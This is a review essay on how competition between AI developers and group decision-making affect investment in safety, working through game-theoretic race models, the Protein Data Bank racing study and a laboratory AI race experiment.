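# Group decisions, competition between AI developers, and investment in safety

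## Who decides, and against whom

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, researchers, computing power and the advantages of arriving first. Within each company, founders, executives, directors and investors divide the decisions among themselves in ways that differ from firm to firm. Both the competition and the division of decisions could affect how much a developer spends on safety. Economists and game theorists have mostly studied the competition, asking whether rivals push one another into carelessness. Psychologists and experimental economists have studied whether groups decide differently from individuals, but hardly ever with AI in mind.

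### Speed, care and who bears the harm

Safety investment means the time, money, staff or computing power that a developer spends on reducing the chance of harm instead of on moving faster. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield when all three were at OpenAI, lists what the money is spent on: collecting and curating data, testing the system, studying its likely social effects, and in some cases technical research to make sure it is reliable. Developers may also make sacrifices that don't appear in a budget. A firm that caps the speed of its self-driving car gives up performance, and a firm that declines to build a certain kind of facial recognition gives up the revenue.

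Delay may be the biggest drawback of investing in safety. A company that arrives first can patent its discoveries or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data or talent before its competitors. Where those advantages are strong, a month of testing is a serious disadvantage. But latecomers may do better, as Askell and colleagues concede, since they can learn from the leader's research and wait until the market and the regulations are clearer. Askell and colleagues, like most people who write about AI races, still assume that being first is worth at least a fair amount.

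Even a developer with no rivals may spend too little on safety, because part of the harm from carelessness falls on other people. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a brake part that could lengthen stopping distances. Buyers who know about such a risk will pay less for the car, so the manufacturer loses money. A pedestrian hit by the car bought nothing, and so had no payment to withhold. Economists call the pedestrian's injury a negative externality, meaning harm to someone outside the transaction. Liability law and regulation shift part of the cost back to the manufacturer. Askell and colleagues argue that these corrections work less well for AI, because customers cannot judge a system that its own makers do not fully understand, and because a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

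A developer can have too little reason to invest in safety even without a rival. Suppose that three months of extra testing would cost a developer 50 million dollars and avert expected harm of 200 million, of which only 30 million would fall on the developer itself, through lost sales and lawsuits. The developer would skip the testing, although society would gain from it. A stricter liability law that raised the developer's share of the harm to 60 million would make the testing worthwhile. But if a rival appeared and the delay also cost the developer a lead worth 40 million, the total cost of testing would rise to 90 million, and the stricter law would no longer be enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction formally, with separate terms for a developer's impatience, the hazard it imposes on others and the contest itself.

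Other industries also reward speed without an obvious collapse in safety. Askell and colleagues think that pharmaceutical firms avoid one mainly because regulators, courts and customers already penalize them for safety failures. If they are right, rivalry does the most damage where nobody yet enforces a minimum level of safety.

### The prisoner's dilemma, with fear and greed

The standard model of mutually harmful rivalry is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by competing whatever the other does, yet both do worse than if both had cooperated. In the example below, two AI developers each choose whether to keep up their safety investment (cooperate) or cut it to move faster (compete, or "defect"). The payoffs come from a worked example in *The role of game riskiness on the expectation-cooperation link in social dilemmas* (Ng, Au and Lai, 2024), but the application to AI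 developers does not. The first number in each cell is Developer 1's payoff.

| | Developer 2 keeps up safety | Developer 2 cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 keeps up safety** | 30, 30 | 5, 35 |
| **Developer 1 cuts safety** | 35, 5 | 25, 25 |

If Developer 2 maintains its investment in safety, Developer 1 gets 30 by doing the same and 35 by cutting its own. If Developer 2 cuts, Developer 1 gets 5 by maintaining its investment and 25 by cutting. Developer 1 therefore does better by cutting in both cases. Developer 2 has the same payoffs, so both cut and get 25 each, when they could have had 30 each by maintaining their investment.

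Researchers label the four payoffs T (temptation, here 35), R (reward, 30), P (punishment, 25) and S (sucker, 5), and any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. These payoffs create two motives for competing. Greed is the wish to gain from the other side's cooperation, and its size is T − R, here 5. Fear is the expectation that the other side will compete and leave the cooperator with the worst result, and its size is P − S, here 20. A developer that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p expects to earn p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S) less by cooperating than by competing, so the incentive to compete that comes from the payoffs is a weighted average of greed and fear.

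The balance of greed and fear affects how much a developer gives up by cooperating. Ng and colleagues compare this game with another in which T = 35, R = 15, P = 10 and S = 5, so greed is 20 and fear only 5. A developer that is 90 per cent sure its rival will cooperate gives up 6.5 by cooperating in the first game and 18.5 in the second. Askell and colleagues put trust first among the factors that help rivals cooperate. The arithmetic supports this for a game dominated by fear, where greater trust reduces the sacrifice. In a single play of a game dominated by greed, greater trust increases the sacrifice, because a player expects to gain more from defecting when it thinks its rival will cooperate.

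People's choices only partly follow the payoffs. In the first study by Ng and colleagues, 146 students in Hong Kong made choices in 20 such games for the chance of a cash bonus. Those who expected more cooperation from the others cooperated more themselves in both kinds of game, which the payoffs alone would not predict where greed is large. But the link was much weaker in the greedy games, where each extra percentage point of expected cooperation raised the odds of cooperating by about 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the fearful games.

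Another way to study the motives is to ask players about them. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, had 236 women undergraduates at Southampton play one round of a prisoner's dilemma and then rate their reasons on seven-point scales. The reasons included distrust of the other player, the wish to earn more than the other player, and the wish to earn as much as possible. The last two are easy to confuse because both can be called "greed". In the table above, a developer that cuts safety against a careful rival adds only 5 to its own payoff but ends up 30 ahead of the rival, so a developer that cares about leading for its own sake has a stronger incentive to cut safety than T − R suggests.

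Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the game leaves out a lot. Safety investment comes in degrees, and a company may cut it without meaning to or be unable to tell whether a rival has kept its word. Real developers also interact repeatedly, which gives them reasons to cooperate that a single round does not. And some AI risks are shared, in that a disaster would harm every developer no matter which one caused it. If that prospect lowered the temptation payoff in the table from 35 to 28 and left the other payoffs unchanged, greed would vanish but fear would be as large as before. Each developer would then prefer to keep up safety, provided that it trusted the other to do so.

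### The number of rivals and the unit of decision

The word "single" often causes confusion in this subject. A single developer is the benchmark case of one developer with no rivals, even if a dozen directors sit on its board. An individual decision-maker is one person who decides alone, even if she has five rivals. A group decision is a choice that several people make together, by discussion, vote or consensus, or through a leader. The number of rival developers and the unit of decision (an individual or a group) can vary independently, which gives four cases.

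| | One person decides | Several people decide |
|---|---|---|
| **No rival** | A lone inventor | A monopoly run by a board |
| **One or more rivals** | Two founders in rivalry | Two firms run by boards |

Comparing cells within a column isolates the effect of rivalry, and comparing cells within a row isolates the effect of group decision. A diagonal comparison mixes the two effects. Someone who compares a cautious monopoly run by a board with a pair of reckless competing founders could credit the board with restraint that really came from having no competitor. All four cells are needed to see whether group decision affects a monopoly and a firm with a rival differently.

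Which cell a firm belongs in depends on who actually makes its decisions. If a founder controls the votes and the directors approve whatever he proposes, the firm belongs in the left-hand column, regardless of its articles of association.

Experiments need the same care. The Hong Kong students played in "groups" of three to six, but each student chose alone and for themselves, so the group size was just the number of players. Wildschut and colleagues always had two players face each other, and varied whether each played alone or belonged to a team of three that would split its winnings. That is closer to the right-hand column, but the team members still made their choices separately. Research of this second kind is the source of the discontinuity effect, the finding that two groups usually compete more in such games than two individuals do.

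### More competitive, or less cautious

Saying that groups compete more is different from saying that they are more reckless. Competing more means choosing against a rival more often, while being more reckless means accepting more risk. A board is both competitive and cautious if it refuses to share its safety research with a competitor but holds back its own product for another round of tests. Two boards can also cooperate in being careless, for example by agreeing to skip the same expensive test.

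In the prisoner's dilemma, competing is often the cautious choice, so a group that competes may simply be protecting itself. Ng and colleagues recall an argument from earlier work that cooperating always risks the greater loss, since only a cooperator can end up with S. In the table above, a developer who cuts safety never gets less than 25, while one who maintains it may get 5.

The trust game shows the same ambiguity. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviews laboratory comparisons of groups with individuals, and Conversable Economist's *Are groups more rational than individuals* (2012) explains this one plainly. The first player receives some money and passes any part of it to the second. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the second player then returns as much or as little as he likes. Groups cooperate less than individuals in both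 roles, passing on less as the first player and returning less as the second. Passing on less is also more cautious, since a selfish partner might return nothing. The second player faces no risk, so caution can't explain why groups return less.

Charness and Sutter conclude overall that groups come closer than individuals to the predictions of standard game theory, which assumes players who calculate well and look after themselves. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the theory predicts that a firm will compete. A developer with no rival could test more where it would bear the damage itself, because a group that calculates better is less likely to overlook that damage. The same trait could therefore lower safety investment in one row of the table and raise it in the other.

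In an AI race, unlike in these games, the choice that helps a company beat its rival is also the dangerous one. In the race model that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) takes from earlier work, each company picks Safe, which costs money and moves it forward by 1 unit, or Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5 units and raises the chance that it loses everything it has earned, including the prize. Evidence that groups compete in a prisoner's dilemma, where competing protects them from the worst outcome, therefore cannot simply be applied to AI races. A cautious group might pick Safe. It might also fear losing the race more than disaster and see speed as the prudent choice, in which case its caution would not benefit anyone outside the company.

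### The firm as one player

Most people who model AI races set this question aside by treating each firm as a unitary actor with one set of aims. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each of two profit-maximising firms chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full racing), and a disaster ends the profits of both. They suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, which would mean treating each state as a unitary actor. In an early model by Armstrong and colleagues, restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), any number of firms trade safety against speed, and all of them receive nothing if disaster strikes. In *To regulate or not* (2019), participants either pay for safety or skip it and move faster, and the risk falls on those who skip it. All three models treat each developer as a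 single decision-maker, though they differ on who suffers from a disaster.

Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers for most of their analysis, but they call this an abstraction and do not find it plausible, since companies consist of people who care what their products do to others. They keep the assumption as a worst case because they think motives other than profit will rarely push against safety. They also warn that continuing to describe companies as driven by profit alone may help to make them so.

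Their defence covers motives but leaves open what happens when people with decent motives decide as a group. Members may restrain one another, or each may feel bound to side with their own group against the competitor. Charness and Sutter object more broadly that textbooks treat firms, and many political and military decision-makers, as individuals when they are actually groups. A model that treats each developer as a single actor can be used to compare one developer with several, but not a founder with a board. Evidence of how group decisions affect safety investment therefore has to come from experiments in which small teams, mostly of students, play for modest sums, from research on leaders who must answer to others, and from the record of how AI developers govern themselves.

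## How rivalry moves resources from safety to speed

Economists who want to isolate the effect of rivalry treat each developer as a single decision-maker and compare a developer that has rivals with one that has none.

### A developer with no rivals

A developer with no rivals still has a reason to hurry, because later revenue is worth less. But a disaster would destroy its own business along with whatever else it harmed, so it also has a reason to test the system before release. Suppose a finished system would earn 100, each month of delay costs 1 per cent of that sum, and a disaster would wipe out all of it. The chance of disaster is 20 per cent if the developer releases the system today, 12 per cent after one month of testing, 8 per cent after two and 7.5 per cent after three. Releasing today is then worth 80 on average, waiting one month 87.1, two months 90.2 and three months 89.7, so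 the developer tests for two months and then releases the system.

If the developer also faces a rival with a 10 per cent chance each month of releasing first and taking the whole market, waiting one month is worth only 78.4 and waiting two months 73.0, so the developer releases today. The risk of disaster rises from 8 to 20 per cent, although testing works as well as before. Two months of testing may already have been too little for society, since the lone developer ignored harm to everyone else, but rivalry alone explains the drop from two months to none.

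### The precipice model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first formal models of this pressure. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is high, but as μ falls, a team can improve its chance of winning more by reducing safety.

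A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a working AI, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team without rivals wins whatever it does, so its expected payoff is s and it chooses complete safety. This is a more favorable picture of a lone developer than the example above, because the only drawback of safety in this model is a lower chance of winning the race. But it makes the model easy to interpret, since any shortfall in safety must come from rivalry.

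If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 don't know their own capability and both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team then has a reason to lower its safety too. At the Nash equilibrium, where neither team can gain by changing its choice alone, both choose a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be with complete safety.

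To derive the general rule, suppose a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to the team than a rival's win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds a risk of ε. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises when skill matters more.

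Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know only their own capability and when they know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ = 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
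| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, which surprised the researchers who built the model. When capabilities are public, the leader needs only enough speed to make the runner-up give up, and the speed required depends on the size of its lead. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.6, while one that is 0.2 ahead can maintain only 0.2, so close races are more dangerous. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI projects were closest to the first column, since people knew their own resources but had little idea how hard the problem was. Developers now compare their systems on public benchmarks, so they can see who is ahead today but not how much work remains.

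Adding teams almost always raises the chance of disaster in this model. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. For instance, with enmity at 0.5 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

Enmity may be the most interesting parameter for the question of who decides inside each team. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, but they take its level as given in their model. If a board resents a rival more or less than a founder does, the team's enmity would depend on which of them decides.

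### One budget for speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of the pool to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe once it arrives.

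They also find that the expected value of reaching AGI, for the firm that gets there, is positive below a critical number of firms and negative above it. Firms race even when it is negative. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), her university's account of the paper, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

A much simpler calculation than theirs shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose n identical developers each spend a share x of their budget on speed and the rest on safety. A developer's chance of being first is proportional to its spending on speed. The first system is safe with probability 0.7 × (1 − x), so some danger remains even if the winner spends everything on safety. A safe system gives its owner a payoff of 1 and the others nothing, while a disaster gives every developer a payoff of −1. Each developer's expected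 payoff is therefore its chance of winning with a safe system, minus the chance that anyone causes a disaster.

A developer that moves a little money from safety to speed wins more often, but its system becomes more dangerous. When all developers behave alike, these two effects balance at x = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

| Number of developers | Share spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Expected value to the winner | Expected value to a loser |
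|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | close to 0 | 30% | +0.40 | (no loser) |
| 2 | 20% | 44% | +0.12 | −0.44 |
| 5 | 29% | 50% | 0 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 31% | 52% | −0.03 | −0.52 |

The threshold in this example is five developers. With ten of them, even the winner expects to lose 0.03, and each would be better off if nobody built the system. But each developer stays in, because dropping out would mean giving up its chance at the prize while still facing the disaster its rivals might cause.

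Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect of extra resources on the risk of catastrophe depends on the same threshold number of firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When the number of firms is below the threshold, it also lowers the risk, because firms can invest more in both safety and speed, but above the threshold it raises the risk. A cap on computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in a market with two or three developers and less likely in a crowded one. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda prefers to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

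The model may also explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. A firm that is racing at a loss would welcome a rule that slowed every firm down, so its calls for regulation can be both sincere and self-interested. If one firm could convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too.

Other models give different results for additional rivals. In an earlier draft, Polborn (2025) studied players who choose how recklessly to pursue a prize and found that the danger arises once there are two players, but that adding more reduces recklessness. A year later he co-authored the paper in which more firms mean more risk. Going from one developer to two increases risk in all these models, but the effect of adding more depends on how the modeller describes the contest.

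Competition can even encourage developers to take care, because they lose customers when a chatbot invents facts or a coding tool deletes files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this point about many kinds of accident, and notes that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on a better product. But it also finds that firms neglect the long-range research that might prevent rare catastrophes, and it cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms sometimes delay deployment to learn from a competitor's experiments. In its model, a race to the bottom occurs when being first brings large advantages, and becomes more likely as the firms' technologies grow more alike.

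### Why a worse disaster may not slow anyone down

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a terrible risk would not make developers stop if the disaster would strike everyone equally. The argument starts from the theory of real options, which treats an irreversible investment as something a firm can make now or later. In that theory, waiting is normally more valuable when a mistake would do more harm. A rival that could take the whole prize reduces that value, and a shared disaster removes much of what is left, because waiting does not protect a developer from a disaster its rival causes.

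Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which each developer loses 1,000, and is worth 50 to its owner if it works. The developer that deploys first expects 45 − 100 = −55, while a developer that waits while its rival deploys expects −100. If the loss were 10,000, they would expect −955 and −1,000. Deploying first is better by 45 in both cases, because a developer faces the same expected loss from the disaster whether it or its rival deploys. Tan calls the conditions under which developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it widens as the disaster grows worse. He also predicts that a smaller, earlier disaster, a "warning shot", would not stop the race as long as the winner still takes everything.

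The cancellation occurs only if the disaster is equally likely whoever deploys. If a developer's own spending on safety changes the odds, the size of the disaster matters again. In the two-developer budget example, raising that size from 1 to 3 lowers the share spent on speed from 20 to 11 per cent. It also lowers the winner's expected value from +0.12 to −0.51, but both developers keep racing because a loser expects −1.13. So in this simpler setting, Tan's conclusion that the suicide region widens still holds, but his stronger claim that the size of the disaster doesn't affect behaviour fails.

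Tan proposes two remedies, liability and sharing the prize. Liability would penalize the developer responsible for unsafe deployment without changing its rival's payoff, so the two developers' losses would no longer cancel out. He calculates that with two players, the liability must equal the combined damage to both, which is twice the loss that one of them suffers. Tan acknowledges that no court could collect after an existential disaster, but he thinks liability could still deter developers beforehand, since they can't tell whether a misaligned system would cause a disaster that courts survive. Sharing the prize would reduce the loss from coming second.

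### How much of the speed comes from the contest

None of these models quantifies the effect. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, attempts an estimate in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He models three developers from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his baseline, the racing developers devote half of their computing power to making models more capable and 5 per cent to safety research, and they reach the second point in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent.

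Most of the benefit comes from having more time, because safety research accumulates month by month and what developers learn early protects every later and more dangerous model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar, non-mathematical argument that a race shortens the time systems spend at each level of capability, and so reduces the total work, including work by AI systems, that can go into making them safe. In Gan's model, spending more on safety without slowing down helps much less. A rule requiring every developer to put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety would still leave a 54 per cent chance of catastrophe.

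Slowing down is hard, though, because computing power keeps growing. In the model it doubles every six months, so a developer that halves its research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays arrival only from 18 months to about 22. By the same formula, delaying it to 69 months requires a research share below 0.1 per cent, so the common rule is close to a pause.

Gan then asks how much of the race's speed comes from impatience, how much from each developer ignoring the danger that falls on its rivals, and how much from the contest itself. At full speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the ignored danger together would make a developer refuse the delay only if it reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075, about a tenth as much, so the contest must account for the rest.

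His other measure is the chance of catastrophe. If he removes the contest first, more than 90 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule disappears. The contest accounts for less of the gap if he removes the ignored danger first, because a developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times too much weight to every private gain from speed, including a better chance of winning. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

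The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements made by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for an example scenario. More importantly, Gan assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing power on research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest's share is whatever the other two forces leave unexplained, and nobody has measured it independently. The fit also fails if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent. The estimate is most useful for showing that impatience and ignored harm, at plausible sizes, are unlikely to produce a race this fast alone.

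In September 2026 six large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit speed, so in Gan's model the race continues at the same pace. If one developer holds back, its rivals slow down by less than it does, and under some prize structures they might not slow down at all. This is less hopeful than the result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on commitment. If every developer published its findings on capability immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real open-source releases fall well short of this because they arrive late and leave things out.

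### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by cutting safety even if it is sure its rival won't. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this doesn't hold for advanced AI, because a developer that builds a dangerous system alone is also exposed to the danger. If disaster is likely enough, the developer would prefer that nobody built the system.

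Suppose a developer gets 10 for winning and −10 for losing to a rival whose system works, and each developer gets −90 in a disaster. If both build, each is equally likely to win. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0. The table shows one developer's payoffs, labelled as in the prisoner's dilemma.

| | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **It builds alone (T)** | 5 | −10 |
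| **Neither builds (R)** | 0 | 0 |
| **Both build (P)** | −4.5 | −18 |
| **Only the rival builds (S)** | −14 | −26 |

At a 5 per cent risk of disaster, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, greed (T − R) has fallen from 5 to −10, so a developer that trusts its rival to hold back will also hold back. Fear (P − S) has only fallen from 9.5 to 8, so a developer that expects its rival to build will still build. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each, and it has two equilibria, one where both developers hold back and one where both build. The game changes from one type to the other at the probability where building alone is no longer better than both holding back. Here a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, so that probability is 10 per cent. If a disaster were 99 times as bad, it would be 1 per cent.

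This is consistent with the finding that firms race for a prize of negative expected value, since the right-hand column contains both results. Building has a negative expected value there even for a developer that builds alone, but if the rival is going to build, building too (−18) is better than standing aside (−26). The essay is about whether mutual restraint could hold once both sides trusted each other, while Tan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe how developers behave when they expect their rivals to race.

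The remaining disagreement is about how to move from one equilibrium to the other. If the risk is 20 per cent, a developer should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 44 per cent likely to do the same. If the risk is 12 per cent, it needs to be 81 per cent sure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted in 2024 that the United States and China could ever be so sure of each other. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his argument that a few months' lead could decide everything and that either side could break out of an agreement too easily. Tan accepts a 2025 result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first, but he applies it only to the period before a race starts. He assumes that once the race is under way, each side takes the other's acceleration for granted.

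The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. A race under way is evidence that the other side is building, but nothing in the payoffs prevents developers from responding to verified evidence that it has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can adjust their speed as they go, high risk rules out perpetual racing.

A harder problem for the stag hunt is that the two developers may disagree about the risk, and so about which game they are playing. A developer that puts the risk at 5 per cent is in the left-hand column and will build regardless of what its rival does. A rival that puts it at 20 per cent would rather hold back, but builds too because it knows the first developer will. Polborn finds something similar in his model, where the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. A large danger therefore makes mutual restraint possible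 only if the least worried developer also believes the danger is large.

### Rushed protein structures

Scientists also race, and in structural biology the resulting carelessness can be measured. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. A team that spends longer can produce a more accurate structure, but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. The archive records objective measures of every structure's quality, such as how much detail the experimental data can resolve.

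Hill and Stein couldn't assign competition to these projects at random, so they used a protein's potential as a stand-in for it. They predicted how many citations each structure would attract from facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points (60 per cent) more likely to end up in a race than projects at the 10th. Teams also finished the high-potential projects more than two months sooner, and the quality of the resulting structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

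Hill and Stein tested whether the structures of important proteins are lower in quality because those proteins are harder to solve. Controlling for complexity hardly changed the results. They also used a comparison group, structural-genomics researchers, whom governments fund to map a wide range of proteins. These researchers care less about being first, and only about 20 per cent of their structures ever appear in a journal, against more than 80 per cent of everyone else's. The quality of their high-potential structures drops less steeply than that of other researchers, whereas it should drop just as steeply if difficulty were the explanation.

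In the last check, a survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to researchers from several fields. Those who believed it was very competitive said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks. This is the closest evidence to a developer skipping tests because of a rival, although participants reported only what they expected to do.

The biologists and AI developers face a similar choice between finishing sooner and checking more. A poor protein structure embarrasses the biologists who published it and misleads a few colleagues, but Hill and Stein find that follow-up work eventually recovers most of the lost quality. They calculate that researchers have spent between 2.3 and 6.6 billion dollars since 1971 on improving structures whose quality suffered because of racing, at about 120,000 dollars for each repeated structure. An AI developer can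 also repair many faults after release, but not the kind of disaster in the models above. That might make it more careful than a biologist, but if it rushed anyway, nobody could repair the damage later.

### Does competition make people behave worse?

Rivalry might also make people less scrupulous in general. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Competition and moral behavior*. They invited research teams to design their own online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, each with a competitive condition and a control, and ran 45 of the designs at the same time. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to the designs and conditions.

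The designs varied widely. In one, participants solved number puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence per correct answer. Those in the competitive condition got another 70 pence if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent. The study measured how much participants exaggerated. In another, participants positioned sliders on a screen, with or without a 10-pound prize for the best of 25, and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

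Competition made behaviour slightly worse, with an average effect of −0.086 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the competitive condition would have behaved worse than one from the control condition about 52 times in 100. The result depended heavily on the design. Four of the 45 experiments found a clear negative effect and one found a clear positive effect, and Huber and colleagues calculate that a single design picked at random could plausibly give anything from −0.48 to +0.31. In the half of the designs that the research teams had rated more highly, the negative effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

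The results differ greatly from those for the biologists, and the two studies probably measure different things. A biologist who skips a check is more likely to win, but in 19 of the 45 online designs, including the one with the sliders, bad behaviour brought no competitive advantage. The small average effect gives little reason to think that having a rival makes people generally unscrupulous. It is less informative about cases where carelessness helps people win, as it does in every model of an AI race. Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence that the effect differed between designs in which misbehaviour could improve a participant's chances and those in which it couldn't, but they had limited statistical power to detect a difference. Their participants were also competing against strangers for small sums, and none could cause a disaster that would harm the winner.

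## What individuals do in a laboratory AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a small version of the AI race, in which players could move ahead by cutting safety but risked losing everything. The online experiments on competition and moral behaviour, by contrast, had little to do with speed.

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Participants were in their late twenties on average, and 44 per cent were South African. The software paired each one with an anonymous stranger. Both played companies in a race for "technological supremacy", with no mention of AI.

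### The rules

In each round, the two players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Each player also earned a few points per round, which depended on both choices. The table shows one player's points.

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe earned 1.4 points more than Safe whatever the rival did. But the main reward was a prize of 100 points, worth 2 pounds, for whoever had gone further by the end. Players who tied got 50 each. Every race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards there was a 20 per cent chance after each round that the race would end, giving an expected length of nine rounds. Since players didn't know which round would be the last, they couldn't save an Unsafe move for it.

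At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk. A loser faced no risk of a setback and kept the points from each round. Throughout the race, both players could see each other's previous move, points, accumulated risk and position.

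### Which game were they playing?

In a nine-round race, two players who always play Safe will tie, so each gets 50 points from the prize and 1 from each round, or 59 in total. Two who always play Unsafe get 68 each if they avoid a setback, or 61.2 on average when the maximum risk is 10 per cent. If one always plays Unsafe and the other always plays Safe, the Unsafe player gets 121.6 before accounting for the risk of a setback, and the Safe player gets 5.4. The table shows the average earnings for these pairings, labelled as in the prisoner's dilemma. It includes a maximum risk of 30 per cent, which the experiment did not use.

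| | 10% | 30% (not used) | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe against Safe (T)** | 109.4 | 85.1 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| **Both Safe (R)** | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Both Unsafe (P)** | 61.2 | 47.6 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| **Safe against Unsafe (S)** | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones, so the game is what game theorists call Deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. Under Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51 per cent, and none of their three versions falls in that range.

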